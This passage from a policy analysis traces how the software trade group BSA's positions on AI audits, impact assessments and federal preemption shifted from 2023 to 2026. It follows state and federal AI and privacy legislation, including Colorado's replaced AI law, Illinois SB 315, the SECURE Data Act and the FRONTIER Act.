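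Pensyl's statement in April 2026 that no professional body certified AI auditors was therefore too broad, but she was right that AI auditing has nothing like the licensing system for accountants. The international standards deal mostly with a company's procedures. An auditor could certify the management system of the employer in the hiring example after confirming that it has a risk policy, trained staff and a schedule of reviews, even if the hiring tool still had a ratio of 0.70. There is still no general standard for checking results across hiring, lending and healthcare, and a single one may not make sense. A sector regulator could write a measure for each field, as New York did for hiring.

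Illinois has since required outside audits for a different part of the industry. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, three months after Pensyl's testimony. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

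These audits will not replace the one Schakowsky asked about. The auditor of a frontier developer, a company that builds a general model, is mainly concerned with severe harm, such as the model helping someone carry out a cyberattack. That auditor would need to understand the developer's safety tests and security controls. The auditor of a hiring or lending tool examines how a particular use affects particular groups of people, and much of the evidence is with the employer or bank. A developer could pass its Illinois audit while an employer used the developer's model in a biased hiring tool.

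BSA's security objection is also stronger for frontier models than for hiring tools, because a stolen copy could be valuable to criminals or foreign governments. An auditor can check a hiring tool's selection rates without access to the model. Illinois has required independent audits of frontier developers, where giving auditors access is harder, and this weakens the argument that access problems rule out audits of hiring tools. The new requirement may also help train auditors and establish auditing firms, but their experience with frontier developers will not give them a method for measuring bias in a loan decision.

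## What BSA asked for later, and what was enacted

### Which requests BSA kept

BSA has consistently opposed mandatory outside audits, but its support for the duties Espinel offered in their place has varied. In Illinois in April 2026, Pensyl supported legally requiring companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI to adopt risk management programmes and conduct impact assessments. She used "impact assessment" for both the developer's and the deployer's reviews, whereas Espinel had called the developer's a design evaluation. Three months later, BSA's (2026) letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee listed seven priorities for federal AI legislation and mentioned neither duty.

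| Request | Espinel to the House, October 2023 | Pensyl to Illinois, April 2026 | BSA to the Senate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management programmes | Requested | Requested | Not mentioned |
| Impact assessments | Requested, with design evaluations for developers | Requested for developers and deployers | Not mentioned |
| Annual repetition | Requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
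| Public certification | Requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Preemption | Asked for national privacy and AI laws | Preferred a single national law but accepted that states were leading | Asked for a national standard that overrides corresponding state rules |

The July letter does not prove that BSA has changed its mind. It lists priorities, and it includes decisions about eligibility for "important life opportunities" among the AI uses that raise more concern. In May, BSA had called for developers and deployers to "undertake robust assessments" in its statement on a Colorado bill, *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026).

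Espinel commented on federal AI law on 20 March 2026, when the White House released its proposals for Congress. In BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), she welcomed the plans to combat fraud, prepare workers for AI and strengthen the tools for testing it, but did not mention a duty to assess high-risk systems. A short press statement about someone else's proposals is weak evidence of a change in priorities, but in 2023 she had told senators not to wait for this duty. BSA probably still supports both duties, since it asked Illinois for them in April, but it no longer prioritizes them in its requests to Congress.

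Certification has been missing from BSA's requests for longer. BSA's April 2024 letter to a Colorado Senate committee praised risk management programmes and impact assessments at some length but did not suggest that companies certify them (BSA, 2024). The omission in Illinois is better evidence of BSA's position, because Pensyl was giving BSA's own recommendations there, while the Colorado letter commented on a bill someone else had written. Certification was the only AI duty in Espinel's proposal that would have produced anything the public could see. Without it, a job applicant could not find out whether an employer had assessed its hiring tool.

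Espinel left the ADPPA's filing duty out of her 2023 proposal but did not argue against it. But in the July 2026 letter, BSA said that regulators can request documents when they suspect a violation, and that this should not become "a routine, proactive reporting obligation". It cited the cost to companies and the risk of leaking confidential information.

BSA raised this objection at least as early as the Colorado letter, in which it asked legislators to remove duties to report discrimination caused by an AI system. It argued that one customer's discriminatory use does not make every other customer's use discriminatory. But if the fault is in a hiring tool's training data, the vendor's other customers may have the same problem and would want to know about it.

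BSA's membership has changed too. OpenAI is not in the member lists from October 2023 and April 2024. *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (Goodloe, 2025), which a BSA managing director gave to a Senate subcommittee in July 2025, includes OpenAI as a member, as do the 2026 lists. The lists do not show whether OpenAI's membership affected any of BSA's positions.

### "Preemption With Precision"

When Espinel testified in 2023, no state had a general law on high-risk AI, so Congress had little to preempt. That had changed by 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes two federal attempts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws.

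BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (January 2026), by its head of US government relations, Craig Albright, suggests a compromise. When Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, its law should displace state laws on that issue, but states could continue to legislate on everything else. Albright expected this to make bipartisan agreement easier. That is sensible, because a member of Congress who likes a home state's law on hiring tools could vote for a federal law on another subject without displacing that state law.

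Albright's example was the safety of frontier models, on which California and New York had both passed laws. He thought the risks, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, were often best handled nationally. Congress could require developers to write a safety framework and disclose information about it, and could override state laws on the same topic. State rules on AI in lending or hiring would stay in force.

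In its July letter to the Senate, BSA made a more ambitious request, for a national framework that covers "both AI development and use" and preempts corresponding state obligations. This does not contradict the January principle, because a federal law on more issues would displace more state laws. But Albright had recommended starting where Congress could already agree and letting national policy develop steadily. The July letter also contains no assurance like Espinel's in March, when she spoke of leaving "appropriate state-level flexibility".

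Both documents leave open how to decide whether two laws address the same issue. Suppose Congress required employers to tell applicants when software scores them, and a state required employers to assess that software for bias every year. The state's assessments would survive if the issue is notice. But if the issue is AI in hiring, the federal notice rule would eliminate them, so a weak federal law could remove strong state protections.

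In 2025 Goodloe told senators on BSA's behalf that a federal privacy law should be "worthy of preemption" and should replace state protections without weakening them. The July letter sets no such condition for AI.

### Privacy bills after the ADPPA

In April 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Maria Cantwell, who had criticised the ADPPA's enforcement provisions, released a draft bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. Like the ADPPA, it limited what companies could use personal data for and required large companies to assess certain algorithms. A later version dropped the sections on civil rights and algorithms. The House committee cancelled a planned vote in June 2024, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

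*America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), traces Maryland's data minimisation rule to the wording of the two failed bills. The rule limits data collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer requested.

House Republicans then wrote their own bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced on 21 April 2026 with eight Republican co-sponsors. The *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) would give people rights to access, correct, delete and transfer their data. They could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that a company relies on for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Companies would generally need consent to process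 sensitive data.

The bill would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company discloses. It has no list of permitted purposes like the one Espinel wanted to expand. A shop that wanted to use delivery addresses for market research could say so in its privacy notice, and its collection would then be judged against that purpose as well. This gives companies the flexibility Espinel asked for but removes most of the protection that the ADPPA's list provided.

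Goodloe supported the bill at a subcommittee hearing on 3 June. According to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2026), she said that 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws and that 21 of them shared one structure, which the SECURE Data Act also used. She said at least 30 amendments to those laws were starting to make them diverge. She urged the subcommittee to advance the bill, but said it would need support from both parties to become law.

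It did not have that support. Three of the ADPPA's four sponsors spoke at the hearing, and only Gus Bilirakis, the Republican, was in favour. Jan Schakowsky complained that Republicans had not included Democrats in the work. Frank Pallone called the limits on data use "notice and consent by a different name", saying companies could do as they liked once they had disclosed it "in the fine print". He also warned that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step.

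Pallone's first criticism fits the bill's text, although the bill requires consent for new uses incompatible with the disclosed purpose. His second shows how far the bill falls short of Goodloe's standard. A federal law that removed protections in Maryland and California would weaken privacy law in those states, even if it extended basic rights to people in the 28 states without a comprehensive law.

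The SECURE Data Act also does not require AI assessments. None of its 18 sections is devoted to assessments, and the law firm Wiley notes in its analysis *SECURE Data Act* that the bill does not require data protection impact assessments even for higher-risk activities. Many state laws do. In her 2025 testimony, Goodloe had listed these assessments among the common obligations in state privacy laws, and Espinel had pointed to them in 2023 as proof that companies could manage AI assessments. Goodloe's opening statement in June 2026 did not mention that the bill left them out.

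The bill's civil rights clause is narrower than section 207 of the ADPPA. It forbids controllers from processing personal data in violation of federal anti-discrimination laws, so it relies on existing bans. It applies only to controllers, which is what Espinel wanted for section 207.

The June hearing appears to have been the last committee action on the bill, which had not become law by early December 2026.

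### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado came closest to enacting the AI duties Espinel had described. Its Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in May 2024, covered AI used in consequential decisions and set separate duties for developers and deployers. Deployers would have had to maintain a risk management programme and assess their high-risk systems every year.

While the bill was in committee, BSA called the bill's main provisions "a strong foundation" but asked for a narrower definition of a consequential decision. The bill covered decisions that affected the cost or terms of a service as well as access to it. BSA wanted it to cover only eligibility decisions that lead a company to provide or deny the service. With that change, the law would probably not have covered a lender's AI system that approved every applicant but charged some higher interest.

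BSA also supported leaving enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general, with no right for individuals to sue. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, testified to the same committee that key parts of the bill matched model legislation from Workday, a BSA member, "almost verbatim". It also warned that companies could avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

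The law never took effect. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, weeks before its start date of 30 June, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. It does not require developers or deployers to have risk management programmes or carry out impact assessments, although Colorado's separate privacy law still requires assessments for some uses of personal data.

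The employer with the hiring tool described earlier would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the tool's role in the decision and how to request more information. The applicant could correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision.

But the employer would not have to compare selection rates. It could comply with the new law for each rejected applicant without discovering that the tool favours one ethnic group. An impact assessment could reveal that pattern, but it would not explain the decision to the person rejected or give them a way to have it reconsidered. Colorado replaced impact assessments with these individual protections, although the two address different problems and it could have required both.

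The new law does fix two weaknesses in Espinel's proposal. It covers software that ranks or scores people if the output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor, so an employer is not exempt just because a recruiter makes the final choice. It also requires developers to tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data.

BSA opposed the replacement while it was before the legislature. In BSA's 6 May letter, *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), Pensyl argued that the bill could make developers liable under the state's discrimination law for decisions their customers made. She also wanted narrower definitions and welcomed the removal of disclosures to the attorney general. She did not ask legislators to restore risk management programmes or impact assessments. BSA's press statement two days earlier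 had described assessments as part of a better approach, but the letter suggests that BSA cared more about limiting developers' liability.

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). In October the state's law department was still revising the rules that implement them. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply with them. The department had kept the January date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

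Arnold & Porter report that the FTC has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even the reduced version of Colorado's law. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as that law. According to Goodloe, the package that California's privacy regulator adopted in July 2025 also covers risk assessments, so companies there will face a form of the assessment duty that Colorado has dropped.

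### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress has meanwhile focused on the companies that build frontier models. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under its main provisions, as described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. They would also have to hire independent auditors, licensed by the centre's director, to examine them twice a year.

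These duties would not require an employer to assess a hiring tool or a bank to assess a loan model. For three years, the draft would suspend state laws that specifically regulate AI development, but not state laws on what happens after deployment, so Colorado's duties on employers and banks would probably survive. Colorado's requirement that developers document their systems is less certain to survive, because developers may do much of that work before deployment.

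On the day of the draft's release, BSA (2026) called it "a credible and substantive effort" and a strong basis for further work. It said it would offer suggestions on the definitions of models, the thresholds for regulation, and the auditing and reporting requirements. The draft fits the principle BSA had published in January fairly well, since its preemption is limited to one part of AI policy. Five weeks later, BSA asked the Senate for a standard on both development and use, and so sought broader preemption than the draft offered.

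On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

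On 19 November, Trahan announced a major change that would make federal law a minimum and let states keep laws that protect people more. This would prevent the problem in the hiring example above, where a weak federal notice rule displaced a state's annual assessments. BSA wants federal law to override state law on any issue Congress regulates, because a federal minimum would still leave companies with different rules in different states. Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November.

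Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SECURE Data Act had become law by early December 2026. Both will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, as Espinel had hoped the ADPPA's sponsors would do in 2023. Democrats will hold the majority in the next House.
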